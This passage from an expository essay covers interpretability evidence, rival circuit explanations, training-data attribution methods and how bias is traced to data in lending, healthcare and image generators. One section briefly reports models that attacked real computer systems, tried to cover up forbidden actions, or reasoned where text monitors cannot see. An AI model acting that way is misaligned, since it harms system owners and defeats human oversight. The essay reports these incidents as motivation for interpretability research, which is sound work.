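1. **State the hypothesis.** She specifies which applications it covers, which questions about the network it should answer, which other explanations she considered, and how she measures error. The score of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

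   L(e) = average of D(network's answer, e's answer),

   where D measures how far apart two answers are. She reports this error even for the best explanation, since the best may still be poor.
2. **Compare with randomised networks.** She applies the same method to copies of the network with random weights, and calculates

   p = (1 + number of copies that fit at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

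If 9 of 100 random copies of the network fit as well as the real one, p = 10/101, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence that training produced what the researcher found. She then repeats the analysis with other samples of applications and other settings, and reports the whole range of explanations that result. She also says whether she has shown that the neurons contain the ratio or that the network uses it, and which alternatives she has not ruled out.

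The second step needn't cost much. With 20 random copies, p can already fall to 1/21, just under 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this test on three claims about trained models. To test whether BERT represents sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of the model. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than random ones. The third claim was that a small language model represents where places are. The model's initial vectors for place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers on top of them lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference from random was clear by the last layers.

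The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. Its later layers outperformed the random ones by a wider margin, and a larger sample might have shown a clear difference. The choice of comparison also affects what a test measures. In the test on places, the random copies kept the trained starting vectors, so the test measured only what the later layers add. Even when a probe does better on the trained network than on every random copy, it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

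### Two accounts of one circuit

Competing explanations can pass all these tests equally well. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets fixed standards for fitting the available evidence.

A circuit from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how the evidence can fail to do that. Suppose that in the lender's network, neurons A and B each switch on when an applicant owes more than 15,000 dollars, and the network refuses her if either is on. One engineer thinks the network refuses people because of A. She tests this by switching B off, and every decision stays the same. Her colleague thinks it is because of B, switches A off, and gets the same result, so both explanations match the network's decisions perfectly.

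A preference for simple explanations can't settle the matter, since each account names one neuron and the two neurons have identical roles. What settles it is to force one neuron on for an applicant with little debt:

| Test | Network | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, nothing changed | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Low debt, nothing changed | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves |
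| Low debt, A forced on | Refuses | Refuses | Approves | Refuses |
| Low debt, B forced on | Refuses | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the last account gets every row right.

Larger circuits allow far more rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every possible *circuit*, or subset of the network's neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons do, giving more than 45,000 explanations for this small network.

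The same neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are 1. It computes OR if we count any output above 0.25 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 0.75.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for each in the network. They used *interchange interventions*, copying a neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly in many parts of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four, perhaps because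 this left less spare capacity.

This last result leaves some hope for large models, which learn many tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in language models from three families. Different groups could often each produce the same answer when the model was unsure, but less often when it was confident.

### One true explanation or more interventions

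In the loan circuit, testing more interventions left only one candidate explanation. As long as some candidate predicts the result of every intervention exactly, each new intervention either rules out other candidates or leaves the list unchanged. Narrowing the list in advance also leaves one candidate, but this assumes that the explanation is unique instead of showing it.

In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between rival explanations. Researchers have disabled apparently important parts of language models and found that other parts compensated, and such backup parts may take over only in certain contexts. Interventions also put a network into states it would not normally enter. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that scores based on interventions can favour one circuit over another of the same size that better matches the undisturbed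 model.

Researchers can also choose the parts in different ways. Many train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break activations down into features that are easier to read than neurons, but the same activations can be broken down in other ways, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons can serve as the parts because they are predictable and can be described concisely. If they are right, the choice of parts is less ambiguous, but A and B would still be interchangeable.

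There may still be a fact about how a network works. Neurons A and B are each enough for a refusal, so the engineers contradict each other only if each adds that her neuron alone is responsible. Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, so some of the 45,000 accounts may be true together, as partial descriptions of a network with redundant parts.

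*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the realist view that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, though it accepts that the best explanation for a particular person depends on her concepts and how much precision she needs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leans towards judging explanations by their usefulness, but points out that a realist has even more reason to care about identifiability, because she can't claim to have found the true algorithm if her evidence fits several. That seems right, though she can still search for the true algorithm. If the evidence can't decide between explanations, she should report all those that fit it.

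The difference matters when an explanation has legal weight. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how researchers search for and score circuits, and examined the implications for a statement filed with a regulator. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A lender filing such a statement could therefore pick the most flattering circuit without saying anything false about how well it fits the model.

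### Anthropic's change of priorities

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once described the goal of interpretability as an extremely accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". The company's interpretability team no longer puts that goal first. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of his reasons for the change concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports.

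These decisions are evidence about what is feasible and what is urgent. They count against any definition that calls a model explainable only if someone can give a complete account of its mechanisms, since the largest models would fail it for now. They are also a problem for Kästner and Crook, who want an account of the whole network. Some researchers are more optimistic about producing one. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to researchers at first, but that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

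The decisions do not show that the idea of a mechanistic explanation is confused. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines such an explanation relative to a particular behaviour and set of examples, so the explanation need not cover the whole network. Anthropic's investigators still ask which internal states caused a model to break a rule, and they can answer by changing those states and checking whether the model still breaks the rule. If their answer holds up against other explanations, it explains that incident, even if nobody explains the rest of the model.

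## Whether training data belongs in the explanation

If researchers worked out every mechanism in the lender's network, they could show the refused applicant how it turns her debt into a lower score, but not why it penalises debt so heavily. To explain that, they would have to look at the past loans and how training on them produced the network's weights.

The main argument for including training data in the explanation of an output is that the data made a difference to the output, which is what most accounts of explanation require. Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan because it penalizes applicants with debts. An account of the computation takes the model's weights as given. But if people with debts had repaid more often in the training data, training would have set a smaller penalty and she might have got the loan.

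Räz allows for this when he says that contrasts can concern the model or the data as well as the input. The applicant can ask why the model refused her but approved her colleague. She can also ask why training on these past loans led to her refusal, when training on others might have led to an approval. Räz adds that people who don't care how a model works may still need that information. For someone who asks only about her own refusal, the best explanation may draw on the model and its training.

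Nobody could provide the whole training history, which Räz considers too large to explain anything, so someone has to pick out the past loans that mattered.

### Two identical models

One objection is that past loans explain where the model came from, not why it gave this output. To test this objection, suppose two lenders each train a formula to imitate the points their loan officers gave three past customers for their debts.

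| Customer's debt | Points from lender A's officers | Points from lender B's officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 0 | +1 |
| 10,000 dollars | −3 | −5 |
| 20,000 dollars | −6 | −5 |

Training finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error. For both lenders, that line is −3 × debt, with debt in units of 10,000 dollars, so an applicant who owes 20,000 dollars loses six points at either. Nobody could distinguish the two models by testing them or reading their weights. The objection is right that the past customers add nothing to an explanation of how the formula turns 2 into −6.

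If each lender deletes the third customer from its file and retrains, lender A's formula stays the same and the applicant still loses six points. Lender B's formula becomes 1 − 6 × debt, and she loses 11. Whether she would still have lost six points if the lender had never had that customer is a question about her output, and we can't answer it from the formula alone.

So the objection shows only that some explanations of an output can leave out the data. In Woodward's terms, the weights and the data are both causes of the output, but the data act only through the weights, so editing the data after training doesn't change the output. Similarly, we can explain how a virus raises someone's temperature without knowing who infected him, but who infected him matters if he wants to know how he could have avoided the infection.

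### Removing one example

*Training data attribution* measures how much particular training examples contributed to an output. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the standard definition, which compares the model with one retrained without the example:

Inf(z_k) = m(θ*(D)) − m(θ*(D without z_k))

Here D is the training data, z_k is one example in it, θ*(D) is the set of weights that training on D produces, and m is the quantity being measured, such as the applicant's points for debt. The influence of lender B's third customer is −6 − (−11) = 5, and the influence of lender A's third customer is 0.

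Retraining a large model once for every example would cost far too much. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted a shortcut from robust statistics, the *influence function*, to deep learning. Instead of deleting an example, one calculates what would happen if training gave it very slightly less weight, and extrapolates from there. Many current methods for language models still build on this formula, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write as

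I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

- z is a training example, and z′ is the case whose output one wants to explain.
- θ* is the list of trained weights.
- L is the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model is on one example.
- ∇L is the loss's *gradient*, a list showing how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
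- H is the *Hessian*, a table showing how fast the gradient itself changes with the weights, averaged over all n training examples. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move. They move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

A positive result predicts that the model would do worse on z′ without z, with a rise in loss of about I/n.

The estimate can be rough for small datasets. Suppose a model has one weight and always predicts that number. Training on 2, 4 and 9 sets the weight to their average, 5, and deleting the 9 would lower it to 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the estimate moves the weight by −4/3, to about 3.67. With a thousand examples, the estimate would be almost the same as the exact answer.

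A worse problem for neural networks is that the derivation assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that networks usually violate this assumption. H is also too large to compute for a language model, so GradSim leaves it out, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it in different ways.

### Two copies of one case

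A *nearest-neighbour* model stores past cases and gives each new applicant the decision made in the most similar case. It uses these cases to make decisions, as other models use weights, so even someone who accepts the objection about origins has to include them in the explanation.

Suppose the two cases most like the applicant's, a and b, are identical, and the lender refused both. A third case, c, is less similar, and the lender approved it.

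| Cases on file | Decision on the new applicant |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | Refuse |
| b and c | Refuse |
| a and c | Refuse |
| c | Approve |

Removing either of the training examples *a* and *b* alone doesn't change the decision, so each has an influence of 0, but removing both does change it. Attribution can cover this case by measuring the effect of removing a whole group, as *STRIDE* (2026) does, with single removal as a group of one.

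Another method uses Shapley values, with training examples instead of features as the players. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes several versions, including one by Ghorbani and Zou from 2019 that uses random orders of the examples. Suppose the payout is 1 if the model refuses the applicant and 0 if it approves her, and c stays on file throughout. If a arrives before b, it changes the decision from approval to refusal and adds 1, but if it arrives after b, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and b's is the same.

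*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this for redundant data. Single-removal scores are zero for every example that has a substitute, while Shapley values divide the value of a group of substitutes equally among its members. With 100 copies of the refused case, each would get a Shapley value of 0.01, which looks negligible even though the copies together decide the outcome.

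The values of 1/2 for a and b also depend on assuming that c stays in the training data. If c can be removed too, the calculation needs a rule for what the model does with no cases at all. If the model approves everyone by default, a and b still get 1/2 each and c gets 0. If it refuses everyone by default, a and b get 1/6 each and c gets −1/3.

Whether the lender refused her because of a depends on what "because" means. If it means that she would have got the loan without a, the claim is false, and so is the same claim about b, but it is true that the lender refused her because of a and b together. Testing each case alone can therefore turn up no reasons even though the data fully account for the decision. If "because" means instead that a was enough for a refusal even without b, the claim is true of both cases. The Shapley value of one half matches neither meaning, since it is an average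 over the orders in which the cases could be added, and no removal changes the decision by half.

A single-removal score of zero can therefore mean either that an example was irrelevant or that the model could learn the same thing from other examples. *Integrated Influence* (2025) argues that deleting an example removes only the information unique to it and leaves whatever it shares with the rest. Each of lender A's three customers has zero influence because the other two still give the same line, but together the three determined the penalty for debt.

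The most useful answer for the applicant is probably the smallest group of past cases whose removal would change the decision. If a clerk entered the same mistaken refusal twice, correcting only one copy wouldn't help the applicant. Finding the group can take a lot of work, since even 1,000 past cases contain 499,500 pairs.

### How well attribution works on language models

The training data of language models repeat the same facts in many documents, so a and b are a small example of a common problem. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem's effect by training Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on made-up facts that it could not have learned anywhere else. Each method then ranked the documents, and the researchers checked what share of those stating a given fact came at the top. They averaged the results over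 three random seeds (a *seed* fixes the random choices in a training run).

When only one document stated each fact, TRAK, a method for tracing a model's output to its training data, found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, another such method, fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing.

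Yu and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy without changing the training data, so much of the failure lay in the methods. The low scores don't just reflect how little one document matters when 49 others state the same fact. Part of the trouble was the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right next word. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of another loss, −log[p/(1 − p)]. If the model is 99% sure of the word that states the fact, the usual loss shrinks that word's contribution to 1% of what the other loss would give it. Standard methods also average over the whole document, which dilutes the contribution of the few important words.

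Yu and colleagues switched to the other loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring word fragments in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included, the simplest method then found all of the right documents, up from 1%. On a separate benchmark of real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the other loss.

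Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on small models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion fragments of text. They chose four grammatical patterns, such as reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") and words like "anymore" that need a negative. For each pattern, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with every sentence containing the pattern removed. The second model generally did worse. On "anymore" and similar words, its accuracy was 54%, compared with 86% for the first model and 50% for guessing. They could then check whether attribution pointed to the removed sentences.

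The results varied by grammatical pattern. The method ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect one that differed only in the pattern. Among the top ten, up to 86% contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives. Many of the others were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But the method needed the incorrect sentence for two of the four patterns, and someone explaining a real output often has no such sentence to compare it with.

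Facts were harder to trace to training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned only one. Removing the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered the model's accuracy by just 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. This suggests that a model often doesn't learn a fact from any short list of sentences that state it.

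### Random seeds

Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, but training is partly random. Two lenders can get the same model from different data. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model if the starting weights or the order of the examples change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define an example's influence as its effect on the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. In a small experiment, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, which a method that compared only averages would have missed.

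Suppose a lender trains 100 networks on the same loans, and 60 of them refuse an applicant. When it retrains them without one particular loan, 55 refuse. Including that loan made a refusal somewhat more likely, but this doesn't show that the network the lender uses would have approved the applicant without it.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compared attribution scores with true single removals, averaging out the randomness:

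1. They took 1,024 passages of text and chose 50 of them at random, before calculating any scores.
2. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small, an old and small language model, once on all the passages and 50 more times with one of the chosen passages missing. That made 2,550 training runs.
3. For each of 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 removals by their average effect, and compared this with the ranking that attribution predicted.

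The correlation between the rankings was 0.40 for Li and colleagues' own method and 0.36 for an earlier one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Both are clearly better than chance, but too low to support a claim that a particular passage caused an output. These figures may even overstate how well the methods work in practice, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 trained models, and a company normally has only one.

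Attribution seems more useful for groups of training examples than for single ones. Li and colleagues also trained GPT2-small on about 233,000 blocks of text. For each of ten test passages, they removed the 128 blocks with the highest attribution scores and retrained the model, which then predicted the passage noticeably worse. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring blocks made it predict the passage slightly better. They have run their method on a model with 70 billion weights, but could check it only by training briefly on the top-ranked examples, not by retraining without them.

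### Matching outputs to training text

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. These studies usually use BM25, a search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It did very well in Yu and colleagues' tests, where made-up names served almost as labels. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, it found reflexives perfectly and tied with the best influence method on one other pattern, but did worse on everything else.

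But a passage that matches the output may not have influenced it. Li and colleagues compared influence methods with a method that retrieves training examples the model represents similarly. Another language model rated these examples more relevant than those from one of the influence methods, but training the model on them for one more step raised the probability of the output much less. A match is good evidence that a passage was in the training data, which may be all that someone who suspects copying needs to know at first. Showing that the output depended on the passage requires removing it and its near-copies from the data and retraining the model.

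The methods disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make about the data. A company accused of relying on someone's work could do this as easily as its accuser. Naming the methods in advance and reporting results from more than one would make such selective reporting harder.

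### What people do with explanations of the data

An explanation can also describe the training data as a whole. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed 27 people such explanations for four imaginary systems. Each described how the data was collected, which groups of people it covered, what errors it contained and what it was suitable for. The data looked fairly balanced for two of the systems, while the other two had warning signs such as small samples and lopsided demographics.

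Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more (a median of 31 against 26.5, on a scale from 6 to 42) and thought them fairer (22.5 against 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 28). Their expertise in machine learning made no significant difference. Two-thirds named the demographic information as the most influential part, and several used it to work out whom a system might treat badly.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the systems with bad data recommended bail decisions and read facial expressions, while those with good data handled university admissions and recognised speakers. People may distrust software that recommends bail decisions regardless of its training data. The study also lacked a group that saw no explanation. The interviews are better evidence that the content of the explanations mattered, since 22 participants said it had affected their trust. The other five trusted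 the systems more merely because someone had provided an explanation, which is worrying.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, later compared summaries of training data with detailed explanations in a study of 32 people. The detailed explanations took more mental effort, but participants preferred them and reported more trust and better understanding. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn that people may understand less than they think. They had asked participants to criticise the systems, but consider the accuracy of those criticisms only a limited measure of understanding.

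Explanations that describe the training data help people judge whether a system deserves trust, but they don't identify the examples behind a particular output. A rejected loan applicant who learns that the training data included few people her age has reason to doubt the model, but she still doesn't know whether that affected her score. It is also unclear how much users want such information. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, based on interviews with ten practitioners, found that end-users were open to explanations based on training data but did not necessarily prioritize them.

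The best evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation comes from healthcare. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023) reports experiments in which people tried to improve a prediction model by adjusting its training data. Those who saw explanations of the data did slightly better than those who saw explanations of the model, and those who saw both did best. The task favoured data explanations because it involved changing the data. A loan applicant can't change the lender's training data, but an auditor who suspects errors in its records of past loans can ask the lender to correct them and retrain the model.

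## Bias seen in outputs and bias traced to data

An auditor who suspects a lender of treating one group unfairly usually starts with the model's decisions, because they are easy to count. The count may show a gap between groups, but not where it came from. To find the source, the auditor has to look at the past loans the model was trained on, and sometimes at what happened before anyone recorded them.

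### Senses and measures of bias

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias as a systematic deviation from some norm, so a model can be biased by one norm and unbiased by another. Its predictions are *statistically* biased if they deviate systematically from the data on past cases. They are *morally* biased if, for example, they depend in an illegitimate way on someone's gender. A model that exactly copies the decisions of prejudiced loan officers has no statistical bias relative to those decisions, but it is morally biased. A model that corrects for the officers' prejudice deviates from their past decisions but may be fairer.

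Auditors often measure bias by comparing a model's outputs across groups. For a lending model, they may check for *equal approval rates*, where the model approves the same share of each group, or *equal error rates*, where the false negative and false positive rates are each the same for every group. The *false negative rate* is the share of applicants refused among those who would repay, and the *false positive rate* is the share approved among those who would default. A gap between groups on either measure is an *output disparity*.

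Fairness measures can conflict, as a dispute over COMPAS showed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Yet COMPAS met another common measure of fairness, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can satisfy both measures. Someone has to decide which measure matters more in a courtroom, because the answer can't be calculated from the data.

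### One audit, three histories

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and the lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The model has no input for group, but it now uses postcode as well as income, debt and job tenure, and the two groups mostly live in different places. In the lender's file of past cases, 60% of group A and 40% of group B are labelled good risks, and the model's output matches the label in every past case.

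The file could have come about in at least three ways.

*Bad sampling.* The file contains thousands of loans to group A but only 200 to group B, all 200 from one branch in a town where a factory had just closed. Many of those borrowers defaulted because they had lost their jobs. In group B as a whole, 60% of applicants would repay.

The file is large and representative, but its labels record whether a loan officer approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. The officers rejected a third of the group B applicants who would have repaid.

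The sample is good and the labels correctly record repayment, but fewer people in group B repay because employers pay them less for the same work.

| | Bad sampling | Officers' refusals | Unequal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B applicants the model approves | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors the auditor finds by checking decisions against the file | None | None | None |
| Group B applicants who would repay | 60% | 60% | 40% |
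| Share of those whom the model refuses | One third | One third | None |

(The table assumes that everyone the model approves would repay.)

An auditor who has only the decisions and the file sees the first two rows, which are the same in every column. The last two rows would help, but the lender doesn't know whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Fazelpour and Danks discuss this as the *selective labels* problem. Even with those rows, the auditor couldn't tell bad sampling from officers' refusals without finding out how the lender put the file together. Explaining the model might not help either, because the model could subtract the same points for the same postcodes in both cases.

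The remedies differ, though. If the sample is unrepresentative, the lender should collect records from other branches and retrain the model. If the labels record officers' refusals, more such records would only make the model copy the officers more closely. The lender instead needs labels that record repayment. It has none for the people its officers refused, so it may have to approve some similar applicants and see whether they repay.

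If the gap comes from unequal incomes, better data would not change it, because the data is already accurate. A labour regulator could act against the employers. The lender could offer smaller loans or longer repayment periods, or accept more defaults.

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, use a similar classification by the mathematician Paola Lopez. If the data doesn't deviate systematically from reality, but the reality is unjust, the bias is *societal*. If the data does deviate, the bias is *socio-technical* when an inequality in society caused the deviation and *technical* otherwise. The bias from officers' refusals is socio-technical, and the bias from unequal incomes is societal. The bias from the bad sample looks technical, but it would be socio-technical if the lender had only one branch near group B because it avoided their neighbourhoods. Fahimi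 and colleagues admit that the line between the socio-technical and the societal isn't always clear either.

Lopez's example is an algorithm that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. It gave women, carers and people from outside Europe lower scores. The service gave no support to people with a predicted chance below 25%, because it thought they were unlikely to succeed. If the predictions were accurate, the bias was societal, and the service could have used the same predictions to give these people more help. So even when a bias is societal, the organisation still chooses how to use the output.

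### Cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) is the best-known study of a biased label. It examines one of the commercial algorithms that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had rare access to the algorithm's inputs and outputs, and to data on patients' later health. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile.

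A simple audit of outputs would have missed the problem. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and made up about 12% of the sample but 18% of the programme, so an auditor comparing selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

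Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Healthcare Dive reported that changing what the algorithm predicts reduced the bias by 84% in a simulation.

A label can be accurate for one purpose and wrong for another, as in this case. The cost data correctly recorded what insurers and patients had spent in an unjust world, but it was systematically wrong as a measure of who needed care. An auditor can't tell whether the data is accurate or wrong without knowing what the output is for, and an auditor who checked the scores only against later costs might have found no problem.

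### Splitting an error gap into parts

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a more formal way to trace a gap in error rates. They divide each group's expected error into noise (N), bias (B) and variance (V), so the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. If many people in group B work irregular hours, one month's income may be a poor guide to whether they will repay. Training on more loans won't fix this, but adding a new input, such as savings, might.

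*Bias* here has the narrow technical meaning of error that arises because the type of model is too rigid. Suppose people in group A repay if they earn at least $30,000, while people in group B, who share more household costs, repay if they earn at least $20,000. If the model can apply only one income cutoff and most loans in the file went to group A, training will put the cutoff at $30,000. The lender will then refuse everyone in group B who earns between $20,000 and $30,000, even if it adds more loans to the file in the same proportions. A more flexible model could avoid this error.

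*Variance* is the error that arises because another sample of the same size would have produced a different model. It tends to be larger for a group with few examples, and collecting more examples from that group reduces it.

Chen and colleagues tried this approach on census records of 32,561 people, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They left gender out of the inputs. The model made more errors about men overall, but it missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, though the margins of error for these two figures overlap. Which group seems worse off therefore depends on the measure. When they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap in false negatives shrank by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data this gap would fall to about four percentage points, while a gap of about eight points in false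 positives would remain.

A search for subgroups with especially large gaps found one among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. The available inputs may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories would help.

Group size alone doesn't determine who gets the worst predictions. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, even though 70.8% of the patients were White. In another test, on ratings in book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. The results suggested that collecting more reviews for authors of the under-represented gender could remove this gap completely.

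This method can help with the lender's bad sample, but it assumes the labels are right. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. If the labels record officers' refusals, the method would measure how well the model predicts the officers' prejudice, and could lead the lender to collect more of the same biased data.

### Training images and generated images

Companies rarely publish their training data, but the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from a public collection of images and captions called LAION. Researchers can therefore compare the images it produces with those it learned from. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) makes this comparison for 62 occupations to test whether the model exaggerates the gender imbalance in its data.

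For each occupation, let T be the percentage of women in the training images and G the percentage in the generated ones. The amplification is then

|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Seshadri and colleagues give an example in which 25% of the training images for "engineer" show women but only 10% of the generated images do. The share of women is 25 percentage points below an even split in the training images and 40 points below in the generated ones, so the amplification is 15 points. They generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and found an average amplification of 12.57 points.

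But the captions in the training data, unlike the prompts, often mention gender, especially when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned it, against 30% of those for men. A prompt that doesn't mention gender resembles only the captions that don't mention it either. Among the training images for "engineer" with such captions, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

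| What the researchers compared with the generated images | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training images whose captions mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without captions that mention gender | 8.66 |
| Training images whose captions most resemble the prompts | 6.76 |
| The same, without captions that mention gender | 4.35 |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because many captions state the gender, and the model nearly always follows them. For captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points.

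Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing the outputs with the wrong part of the data. Correcting the comparison changes the explanation, but someone who asks for an engineer still gets an image of a woman only one time in ten. Some of the cause may also lie outside LAION, since Stable Diffusion processes prompts with part of another model, CLIP, whose training data isn't public.

A later audit covered far more words. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the 400-million-image version of LAION. For each of more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in images whose captions contain the word. They then measured how strongly models associate each word with women or men. A straight-line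 fit based on the shares in the data accounted for 57–71% of the variation across words in one CLIP model's gender bias, depending on the test images, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion's.

Girrbach and colleagues measured a correlation and didn't retrain any models, so their result doesn't show that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. Their statistic also doesn't measure amplification. Suppose women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of the training images for three words, and in 30%, 50% and 70% of the generated ones. A straight line fits these figures perfectly, so the data would account for 100% of the variation, even though the model has doubled every imbalance.

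Their results on race were inconclusive, because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white. But they found that people the classifiers labeled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected in images whose captions contained words about crime. We can't tell from that count which of the lender's three histories applies. News sites may choose such photographs more often, caption writers may describe the same events differently, or the pictures may come from places at war.

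### Whether bias is a data problem

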